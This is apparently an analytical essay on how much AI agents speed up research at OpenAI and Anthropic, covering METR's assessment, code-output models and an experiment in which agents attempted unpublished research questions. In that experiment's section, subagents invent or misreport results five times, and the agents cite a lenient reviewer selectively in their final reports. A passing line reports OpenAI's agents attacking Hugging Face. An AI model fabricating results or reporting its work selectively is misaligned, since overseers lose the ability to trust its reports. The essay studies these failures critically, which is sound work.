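In a November follow-up, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's newer data that the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than influential forecasts had predicted. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* cites Theo Jaffee, who draws similar conclusions from OpenAI's data. It contrasts these conclusions with METR's view that AI has substantially accelerated progress at Anthropic.

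The slow growth of the 80% horizon matters a lot for whether AI could soon do research alone, but less to a researcher who can quickly check the AI's work and catch its failures.

### What researchers say they still do better

OpenAI's staff told the company that they are still better than agents at choosing promising research directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, according to iXBT. TechRadar says that agents also plan experiments poorly, and that their work can look complete but contain mistakes that need a lot of human correction. Infobae reports that some researchers told OpenAI that agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop", which people have to review closely before they build larger experiments on it.

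These are opinions, and people may overrate the skills that make them hard to replace. But these researchers see agents fail every day. They are also less likely to be simply hostile to the tools, because those who complain about slop also say they would give up 40% of their team to keep the agents.

OpenAI's usage data are consistent with what the staff say but don't prove it. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced between January and August. But a plan may be a page long and the code that carries it out thousands of lines, so planning would be a small share of the text even if agents did all the planning. The amount of text is a poor guide to who makes the important decisions, as the amount of time was in Owen's interviews.

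Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described a similar division of work in March 2026. A year earlier he typed all his code in Vim, a plain text editor, without even using autocomplete, because he was "very pedantic" about it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, which summarises his interview with MIT Technology Review, reports that AI can now do experiments in a weekend that used to take him a week of coding. He would not let it design a whole complex system, and he said that how useful the tools are depends on the person and the task.

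In the month Pachocki's account appeared, agents completed only 13% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. An experiment that needs a week of coding is much longer. He may have corrected the agents as they worked, chosen experiments that suited them, or described his best results. Correcting agents and choosing suitable experiments would both take the kind of expertise a chief scientist has. He also describes how long he waits for an experiment, not how much of his own time it takes. If the agent works alone for most of the weekend, the saving in his own time could be larger than the saving in days.

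Researchers gave OpenAI a comparable example in November. TechRadar reports that testing experimental tools used to take them several days and now takes one day. In both cases, agents help researchers try out ideas faster, but the researchers still have to decide which ideas to try.

OpenAI's researchers have also put more of their own effort into safety and alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The documented time they spent on it rose by 77% between January and September. The growth came partly from new hires, and it sped up after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so the increase alone doesn't show that agents freed people for this work.

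### Who had the main ideas behind the new models

For the November report, OpenAI asked researchers where the central ideas behind two of its models came from. GPT-6 Astra came out in September. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November, the day before the report, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

Infobae gives the answers by team. Researchers in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, credited people with every idea they considered central to GPT-6 Astra and said models had only helped carry those ideas out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, pretraining researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was his own but only began to work well after Codex suggested a change.

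Researchers working on post-training (the later stage of training, which shapes how a model behaves) and on safety monitoring credited people with every main idea they named for both models.

It is hard to assign credit for an idea that develops in conversation. A researcher may remember the suggestion he accepted and forget the ten he rejected, or believe he thought of something that Codex had mentioned an hour earlier. For the idea that worked only after a change, the suggested change may have been worth as much as the original idea. The evidence for a change between the two models comes from a few people in one area, so it could easily reflect which projects they happened to discuss.

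Still, we would expect to see this kind of change early if agents were beginning to contribute ideas as well as code. OpenAI also seems to consider the newer model more capable of contributing to research. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. That rating describes what the model can do, so it doesn't show that the model or its predecessors came up with any of the ideas.

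One pretraining researcher told OpenAI that he thinks he is better than the agents at knowing which ideas deserve attention, but has no confidence this will last any length of time. His doubt carries some weight because he works in the one area where colleagues said Codex had helped with the ideas themselves. OpenAI's figures can't show whether he is right, because they record how often agents finish the tasks people give them. To test his advantage, OpenAI could have researchers and agents rank the same untried ideas, then run the experiments and see whose top choices worked.

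## Anthropic: large personal gains and a smaller gain for the laboratory

In polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff using the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR, which spent eleven weeks inside the company between August and October, estimates that the pace at which Anthropic's models improve has roughly doubled, and attributes most of the increase to AI. The staff's figure is probably too high, but even accurately measured personal gains could be much larger than the gain for the whole laboratory.

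### What staff delegated in 2025

Huang and colleagues (2025) studied their coworkers at Anthropic in August 2025. They surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, held 53 detailed interviews and examined how staff used Claude Code. In *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, Shibu (2025) reports that staff got more done and succeeded at technical tasks outside their usual expertise.

Staff nevertheless said they could fully delegate only 0% to 20% of their work, mostly tasks that were boring or easy to verify, according to HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari*. The break-even rule explains why staff would delegate these tasks first. Suppose renaming a setting throughout a program takes three hours by hand, five minutes to describe and five minutes to check. Delegating it saves time if the agent succeeds in more than about 6% of attempts. A design decision can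 take as long to check as to make. Staff still kept some part of the rest of their work for themselves, even if Claude wrote most of the code.

About 27% of the work they did with Claude was on tasks they would not otherwise have done, which can lead people to overestimate their own gains. Someone who uses Claude to finish in 25 hours work that would have taken 100 hours by hand seems to be 4 times as productive. But if 27 of those 100 hours were for tasks she would otherwise have skipped, and those tasks turn out to be worthless, she is only 2.9 times as productive (73/25). The true gain lies between 2.9 and 4 times, depending on how useful the extra work is.

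Many staff worried about losing the deeper skills they need to write and check code. One said that when producing output is so easy and fast, it gets harder to take the time to learn something. People who stop writing code may also get worse at supervising an agent that writes it. In the sparse-attention example, the director has to think to check whether memory use fell, and she is more likely to do so if she has built such a model herself.

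Staff also asked Claude questions they used to ask colleagues, and one person said less experienced coworkers came by less often. Claude may well answer those questions correctly, but an experienced colleague might also have pointed out that the experiment behind the question wasn't worth running. Junior researchers may learn much of their research judgment from comments like that.

These are worries, and a survey can't show whether anyone's skills had declined. The figure for how much work staff could delegate is also out of date, because Anthropic has released several much stronger models since August 2025.

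### How much faster the models are improving

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

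According to METR's list, reproduced in the newsletter thezvi, the material METR could see included benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff surveys, internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously, and figures on training compute, headcount, code output, and spending on agents. METR also interviewed about fifteen key employees. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

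METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as finding about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

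Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. Members of its team disagreed, but most of those who worked on the assessment settled on a doubling, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

The estimate depends partly on models the public can't use. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The technical report for Haiku 5.5, which it did release, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

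The estimate also depends on how METR analyses the scores. Other reasonable choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). To explain the drop to 1.4, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, exaggerating the later growth, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR's central estimate is reasonable, but the case for some acceleration is much stronger than the case for a doubling.

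The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that the index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, which depends more on mathematics at the top end. A laboratory can train models on millions of tasks that a computer can mark, but it has no comparable way to mark a choice of research question. Scores could therefore rise quickly while the models' research judgment improves slowly.

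### How much of the increase comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

An 80% share of the acceleration is a much smaller share of total progress. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 20. AI would account for 8 of the 10 extra points, so without AI the index would rise by 12. Progress with AI would be about 1.7 times as fast as without it (20/12). The same calculation gives about 1.2 for an overall speedup of 1.3 times, and about 2.1 for a speedup of 3 times.

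These figures compare progress with the period before October 2025, when staff already used AI and told Huang and colleagues that they got more done with it. The gain compared with using no AI could be somewhat larger than 1.7.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and much less through work it does entirely alone. METR concludes that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon. This part of the assessment rests largely on what employees said, which is weaker evidence than a measurement. If the employees are right, most of the gain still depends on people who choose the work, correct the agents and judge the results.

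### What Anthropic means when it says Claude "leads"

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic uses "leads" for work at level 4 of its automation scale, which Claude does under human supervision. This seems close to level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, where a person still corrects and approves the work. Claude can lead a project in this sense even if a researcher thought of it and rejected the first two attempts, so the 26% figure does not necessarily conflict with what Anthropic's staff told METR.

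The figure also doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If people used to do that 26% of the work themselves and now spend no time on it, the same staff could do about 1.35 times as much (1/0.74), though supervising Claude uses some of the time saved. If the 26% is extra work that nobody would have done before, it saves no time, and the gain depends on how useful that work is. The figure excludes the help Claude gives with much of the other 74%.

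Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the ratings could contain the same kinds of mistakes as the classifications in its study of Claude Code sessions. A model that reads a log can identify who wrote the code and ran the experiment, but it may miss a corridor conversation where two researchers decided what to try.

Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead internal research by mid-2027, and that this research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months makes this less far-fetched. But people hand over the easiest work first, and OpenAI's success rates vary widely by type of work, which suggests that the remaining work could be much harder to automate.

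### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for the public version. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

The material missing from the public report includes estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more capability Anthropic gets from the same computing power), key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Bot Mutiny also notes that the report gives no acceleration figures for individual stages of training, so readers can't check whether AI helps most with writing code, preparing data or something else. Those figures would have been the most useful for understanding which human skills still limit the work.

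Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. That concern is real, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, which competes with those developers.

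Readers could judge the 80% estimate for themselves without the redactions, but they might still disagree about it. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them.

METR disclosed several other limits on its independence. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

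Anthropic had been more cautious in public. In August, it said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. METR also read a private version of that report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the overall speedup could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

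The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. The difference gets attention because a doubling is a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. McCandlish wrote in November that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

### Why staff report 12 times and the laboratory gets 2

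The figure of 12 times comes from informal polls on the company's Slack. According to The Indian Express, it was about twice what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The median in an Anthropic survey in March was 4 times. If we take these figures at face value, personal gains tripled in about seven months.

Infobae reports that METR calls the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because a gain for individuals is different from a gain for the company.

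Part of the difference comes from computing power. Researchers need it to run experiments, and they don't get more of it by writing code faster. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

speed of research = (researchers' output)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

Each quantity in the formula is a multiple of its earlier level. If researchers really got 12 times as much done with the same computing power, research would go 3.9 times as fast. Getting about 2.5 times as much done would be enough to make research 1.7 times as fast, which is roughly AI's share of the acceleration METR found. The exponents are guesses, but under any formula in which experiments need computing power, research will similarly speed up by less than individual researchers do.

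The two figures also cover different periods. Staff were describing the latest internal model, which they can't have used for more than a few months. METR's figure covers the year since October 2025, and staff had weaker tools for most of that time. Research done with the latest model may not affect benchmark scores until Anthropic trains the next one. If the polls are even partly right, the measured pace should rise further.

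The amount of research needed to gain a point on the index also varies. If each point takes more work than the last because researchers have already found the easy improvements, they would have to more than double their output to double the growth of the index.

Anthropic's staff may have been estimating speed rather than value. METR's wider survey of technical workers asked about value separately and found much smaller gains. They may also be wrong about their gains, as the developers in METR's first trial were, although Anthropic's staff use agents far more than those developers did.

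No one can say how much each of these contributes. Under Greenblatt's formula, computing power alone reduces 12 to about 4, so the other differences and exaggeration must explain the rest.

### METR's objections to an earlier staff survey

METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of surveys in May 2026, when it reviewed part of the company's February risk report. The report claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, and it cited a survey of staff who used the model as one piece of evidence of the model's limits.

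METR thought the survey provided little evidence either way because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic's framing of the questions could have influenced the answers. METR also pointed to its own research on how badly people judge AI's effect on their work. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which can noticeably change the result in a survey this small.

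The risk report also did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work itself, which is roughly what METR found a few months later. A survey question about whether a model can replace a researcher will not detect this speedup, because every respondent could answer "no" while getting twice as much done.

METR recommended larger surveys with finer answer options and different framing, along with other evidence that would show changes earlier. It agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including the survey.

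### From eight times as much code to researchers' output

Counting code avoids relying on people's judgments of themselves. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In July, Kwa concluded from this figure that coding agents had probably more than doubled the value of each researcher's output, with a central estimate of about 2.5 times. He notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and that only Claude has checked his mathematics.

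His simplest model treats research as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and planning experiments:

Y = C^β × R^(1−β)

Y is the value of the research, C is the amount of code, R is the amount of other work, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets β at 50%, roughly the median of the values people told him were reasonable. He also assumes that AI doesn't help with the other work. C then rises by a factor of 8 while R stays the same, so Y rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. METR's example with documents and pull requests used the same square-root rule.

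The choice of β matters a lot. If researchers spent only a third of their time coding before AI, the gain would be exactly 2 times, and if they spent 60%, it would be about 3.5 times. Kwa says a more thorough analysis should vary β.

He does vary another assumption about how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work, which his more general model measures with σ. When σ is low, extra code is of little use without more thinking and planning. When σ is high, researchers can replace much of their other work with code. The table shows what must have happened in each case for code output to rise eightfold.

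| σ | Coding speed per hour | Share of time spent coding | Gain in research value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

The last column hardly changes. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will spend less time on it, so they must code extremely fast to produce eight times as much code, which frees a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they will code nearly all day, and a smaller increase in speed is enough to produce the same amount.

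The result is this stable partly by luck. Near σ = 1, changing σ by one unit changes the logarithm of the gain by about

β(1 − β)[(ln M)²/2 − ln M],

where M is the increase in code. This is zero when ln M = 2, or M ≈ 7.4, and Anthropic's figure of 8 happens to be close to that. With a fourfold or twentyfold increase in code, σ would matter more.

Demirer and colleagues' study of software output gives a reason for doubt. Their best fit for σ was 0.25. With that value, Kwa's model gives a gain of about 2.5 times, but researchers would have to code roughly 270 times as fast and spend less than 2% of their time coding, which is implausible. The two models differ in several ways, so 0.25 may be the wrong value for Anthropic. But the mismatch could also mean that many of the extra lines of code are worth less than the old ones.

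To examine that possibility, Kwa separates low-stakes code from high-stakes code, which AI speeds up less. If low-stakes code took up 70% of coding time before AI, researchers in his model write it about 14 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.4 times as fast. The gain in research value then falls to 2.39 times, and other splits he considers plausible give 2.33 to 2.66.

AI may also write longer code for the same task. In METR's first trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase in code by a middle value of 1.83 leaves an increase of about 4.4 times, which reduces the gain to between 1.84 and 2.08 times. Kwa doubts that verbosity explains much more than this. Code per person was already 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of it, and then rose to 5.8 and 8 times with later models that didn't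 seem much wordier. But he concedes that researchers who no longer have time to read the code may let it get longer.

Some of the extra code may add something new but unimportant. People at METR have used agents to diagram how a project's tasks depend on one another, and to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check. Researchers may also write more code because it has become fun. Kwa's model assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that most advances their work, an assumption he calls somewhat dubious.

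A reader commented on Kwa's post that their team can now test more product ideas in code, and more cheaply, but finds good ones about as often as before. This could mean as often per idea tested, in which case the team is finding more good ideas, or as often per month, in which case the extra tests have made little difference and the team is limited by how many good ideas it has. A count of merged code would look the same in both cases.

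In April 2026, Anthropic had said that AI's effect on its overall progress was "well short of" a sustained doubling, and that AI was helping mostly with engineering rather than research judgment. Kwa thinks this is consistent with his own estimate, because he measures researchers' output and Anthropic was measuring the progress of the whole laboratory. Greenblatt's formula converts Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 into a gain of about 1.7 for the laboratory, nearly the same as the part of METR's later figure attributable to AI. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because the two estimates refer to different months and changing β from a half to a third would have removed the agreement.

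## Agents given unpublished research questions, judged by the authors

In mid-2026, two AI agents each spent six days, with nobody directing them, on a question from an unpublished machine-learning paper. They did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. Each agent gave up its most ambitious ideas after a few small tests, then spent most of its time defending a less interesting conclusion. Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents fail at research, but the records show in unusual detail how these two went wrong.

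### How the experiment worked

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called shadow evaluation. The researchers give an agent the central question of a good paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's authors review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't have learned the answer in training and can't find it online, and the reviewers have already spent months on the same problem.

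They chose two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers' authors wrote the questions and tried not to hint at promising approaches. They also helped set budgets they thought were enough.

Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and ran in OpenClaw, an open-source program for operating agents. Each had $3,000 to spend on the model, plus credits for renting processors, a Linux machine and web access. Each agent could check its remaining time and money at any point and delegate work to subagents. It was told to write a paper worthy of a top conference and was given the NeurIPS review form. A subagent reviewed each draft, seeing only its PDF, and the agent was also supposed to consult three outside AI reviewing tools.

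In trial runs, agents committed to an approach too early, so Kirgis and colleagues barred them from writing the paper during the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough.

Nobody helped the agents with the research itself. The team fixed a bug in OpenClaw. After both agents submitted papers that fell short of their own reviewer's standard, the team extended the five-day deadline by a day. It also asked for a rewrite because the prose was very hard to follow.

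### The personas project

The first question was whether researchers can describe a language model's persona (its stable pattern of behaviour) as a position in a space of traits and control it by changing the model's weights. The usual alternative, activation steering, alters the model's internal signals while it runs. The agent had to produce a method, evidence about whether traits can be combined, and at least one test on a behaviour it hadn't trained the model to show.

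The agent planned about 42 hours of exploration covering three methods. The first gave some basic positive results, so the agent dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. It had aimed to show that trained traits carry over to other behaviours, but dropped that claim when an early test found no effect. It then repeated the negative result on models of several sizes.

The first AI review scored the draft 3 out of 10, and the agent ran the stronger experiments the review required. In one of them, the agent gave a rival steering method the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. In the extra day, the agent spent nine hours testing a new method, which also failed. It finished with almost two thirds of its model budget unspent.

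David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, one of the authors of the original paper, gave the result 2 out of 6, a "Reject". Most of his objections concern the design:

- The agent studied five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) without a principled reason for choosing them. When it added five more, the results no longer held. The human researchers' paper, *Persona Cartography* (2026), uses the five broad personality traits that psychologists commonly measure.
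- The agent measured a trait mainly by counting words from a list. A model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words, so the count can rise even if little else about its behaviour has changed. The human researchers used an AI judge that they had calibrated against a human-validated panel, along with multiple-choice tests.
- The training texts were few, and the agent had written them itself or generated them with the model. Africa suspected that this was largely why it failed to produce harmful behaviour, which is difficult to elicit even with good data.
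- The agent compared its trait directions with random ones, but not with the change that training on ordinary instructions produces. Without that comparison, a direction might reflect training in general more than the trait.

The third problem is the most serious. A null result is informative only if the experiment would probably have detected a real effect. The training data here may have been too weak to reveal one, so the agent dropped its most interesting hypothesis without testing it properly.

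The framing was also weak, because the agent described the geometry of its trait space but didn't show what anyone could do with it. *Persona Cartography* reports that the human researchers could strengthen, reverse and combine traits by simple arithmetic on the weights, and that they used this to correct some common faults in models. Africa wrote in a side comment that the agent had missed the point of their paper, though this was partly because the question it received didn't spell out that point.

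He did find one unexpected result significant. Training a model only on a misaligned style made it sound misaligned but not behave that way.

### The tabular data project

The second question concerned prior-fitted networks, which make predictions from tables such as patient records. They read labelled examples together with new rows and predict the missing labels without further training. If the new rows come from a different population, accuracy can fall without warning. The agent had to design, justify and test an alarm that went off when accuracy dropped but not when the data changed harmlessly. The alarm also had to use a property specific to these networks.

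The agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, with more than 100 hours left before the original deadline. It then argued that looking inside the network gives no advantage and wrote a paper about this negative result. Ten rounds of AI review each ended in "Weak Reject", but the agent never returned to the original task of building an alarm.

The agent's technical work was often good. When four rented machines kept crashing, it traced the problem to a missing system directory. When a repeat of the experiment on a second network seemed to reverse its main finding, it checked the statistics and found an error.

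The finished paper made three main claims. The first was that no alarm can detect a change in how labels depend on the data if the data look the same. This is true but unsurprising, because without the new labels there is nothing to detect. The second was that methods using signals from inside the network do no better than methods that don't use them. The third was that a simple test based on the network's confidence beat two established detectors, Detectron and D3M.

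Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed this project and gave the paper 1 out of 6, a "Strong Reject". He agreed from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work, but called it "a huge leap" to conclude that no such signal could. The individual results were apparently correct, but the paper interpreted them too broadly.

The paper described the confidence test in two incompatible ways, and he also judged that the test was either identical to one earlier method or a fraction of another. The agent had tested most of its methods on artificial changes to the data, and had written its own version of D3M although the original code is public. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the agent's test scored 0.76 on artificial changes but only 0.60 on real ones.

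### What the human researchers found instead

In November, *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presented an alarm that does use the network's internals. The paper has the same four authors as the unpublished one and answers the same question, so it is probably a later version.

Their method, CALD, works on the decoder, the last part of the network, which turns internal signals into predictions. It starts with some familiar rows whose labels are known, called the anchor, and a batch of new rows. CALD records the network's predictions for the new batch, then briefly retrains the decoder to contradict those predictions while staying correct on the anchor. If the new rows resemble the anchor, these goals conflict, and the error on the anchor stays high. If the new rows are very different, the decoder can change its predictions for them without disturbing those for the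 anchor, so the error on the anchor falls.

One retraining step changes the anchor error by about

−η(‖a‖² + a·e),

where η is the step size and a and e are the gradients for the two goals. When the goals conflict, a·e is negative and the error falls more slowly. CALD first runs this procedure many times on familiar data. It raises the alarm if the final error for a new batch is lower than in about 95% of those runs.

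The agent's instructions had mentioned most of the components of the human researchers' method. They named Detectron and D3M, which also work by making a model disagree with itself, and stated that the decoder's gradients were available. The human researchers combined these and found that the useful signal is the error on the anchor.

Nguyen and colleagues' result is weaker than the reviews might suggest. The table averages their main results over seven harmful and seven harmless changes. For two networks, it compares CALD with a simple measure that uses only the network's confidence in its top answer.

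| | Alarm on harmful changes | Silence on harmless changes |
|---|---|---|
| CALD on TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| CALD on TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| Confidence alone | 95% | 45% |

On TabICL, CALD catches as many harmful changes as the confidence measure and raises fewer false alarms. On TabPFN, it catches fewer harmful changes and raises almost as many false alarms. The comparison is approximate because the main results don't list the confidence measure separately for each network. The researchers also tuned CALD's step size with some knowledge of the changed data, though they report that a fixed step size gives similar average performance.

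The agent was therefore wrong to rule out a useful internal signal, but the advantage it missed seems modest. Nguyen's criticism of its reasoning holds however useful the signal is, since six failures could not have shown that no useful signal existed.

### Where the faults were visible

The table sorts the main faults by the stage at which they entered the project.

| | Personas | Tabular data |
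|---|---|---|
| Framing | Described a trait space without showing a use for it | Replaced "build an alarm" with "show that internals don't help" |
| Design | Hand-picked traits, weak training texts, a missing comparison | Mostly artificial changes, a home-made version of a rival method |
| Analysis | Counted words that training had taught the model to use | Gave two incompatible accounts of the same test |
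| Interpretation | Read a failed attempt to produce harmful behaviour as a finding | Went from six failed signals to a general claim |

Most of these faults were visible in the write-up. The review subagent, which saw only the PDF, objected to the hand-picked traits, the word lists and the home-made rival. It also pointed out that six failed statistics don't prove that internals have no advantage.

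The agents made poor use of these reviews. The reviews mixed serious objections with many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. They narrowed their claims and added caveats but kept the same approach. The subagent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. One lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited it in their final reports.

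Both papers were bad, so an AI reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. To find out whether AI reviewers can already judge research better than agents can produce it, someone would have to test them on good papers as well.

Some faults were much easier to recognise with knowledge of the field. Nguyen could name the earlier methods that the confidence test repeated, and knew that many real datasets with changed populations were available. Africa knew that harmful behaviour is hard to elicit, so he blamed the training texts instead of accepting the null result. Both could also use their expertise to tell which objections were fatal.

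Other mistakes are hard to see in the papers, which read as thorough negative results. Only the logs show the two methods the personas agent never tried and the 100 hours the other agent had left when it gave up. A director who read the log on the first day could have asked, in one sentence, for a test on real data before the agent abandoned an idea. It's unclear from the experiment whether that would have made either project succeed, but Kirgis and colleagues suspect that more time alone would not have.

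The team found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments to make their papers more appealing. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught all five.

### The rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol

To see whether OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, keeping the same time limit and model budget. Whenever the agent stopped early, a loop restarted it and gave it a review by another copy of the model.

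This agent also made no new contribution, reported a negative finding and ran experiments that were too small. Its paper had badly formatted figures and no appendices. The agent did find and use a real dataset with a changed population, something the first agent had mostly avoided.

GPT-5.6 Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Most of the money went on trying different hypotheses, so little remained for testing its best candidate at a larger scale or writing the paper. A larger budget might have helped. The Opus agents, by contrast, stopped with most of their money unspent, so a lack of funds is unlikely to explain their failure.

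The rerun makes it less likely that one model or one program caused the failures. It provides less evidence about quality, because Kirgis and colleagues report no score from Nguyen for the second paper.

### How much two rejections show

If agents could satisfy the authors on half of all such questions, they would still fail both of two questions a quarter of the time. With a success rate of 78%, they would fail both about one time in twenty. Before the experiment, twelve of the study's coauthors estimated the chance of at least a weak acceptance, and their median estimate was 30%, which is consistent with two rejections.

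The study also had no comparison with a human expert working for six days. The agents fell short of work that had taken the original authors months and far more computing.

The reviewers may have favoured their own approach, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. Africa's side comment shows that he had his own paper in mind. Stephan Rabanser, an author of the tabular paper, was also on the core team that ran the experiment. Some members of that team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without people. Two of them write for AI as Normal Technology, which acknowledges that this position could have influenced the research.

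Bias of this kind could easily lower a paper's score by a point. It's unlikely to explain scores of 1 and 2, because most of the objections are specific and the AI reviewer, which had no paper of its own, raised many of them too. The reviewers also found things to praise. Africa gave the agent 3 out of 4 for originality, and Nguyen praised the paper's openness about its limitations. NeurIPS would have rejected both papers without review because they exceeded its nine-page limit.

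Favouritism could matter more if an agent produced a sound paper that took a different route from the reviewers' own. They would then need to judge it without comparing it to theirs. To test for favouritism, other experts could review agents' papers alongside human ones without knowing which were which.

A reader of the AI as Normal Technology essay objected that the experiment measures OpenClaw as much as the model, since managing time and keeping track of goals depend on both. A bug in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts in the tabular project and five in the other, and the agent lost some of its context each time. This may be part of why the agents tended to forget instructions. However, a similar setup with an older model had built and released an iPhone app, so this kind of setup can sustain a long engineering project.

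The models tested are also no longer the strongest available. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's best model at the time because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research. They plan to repeat the experiment with newer models and more papers.

If agents' judgment stays weak, it will limit how much they speed up research as a whole, however good their engineering becomes. AI as Normal Technology makes this argument but predicts quick progress on tasks where a program can score each attempt. Agents have already beaten human researchers on such tasks.

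### Four earlier attempts at autonomous research

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts at research with older models. Six agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro generated ideas, planned experiments and evaluated the results, while Claude Code wrote the code and the papers. Three of the four projects failed. The fourth became a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required each paper's first author to be an AI system and accepted 48 of 254 submissions.

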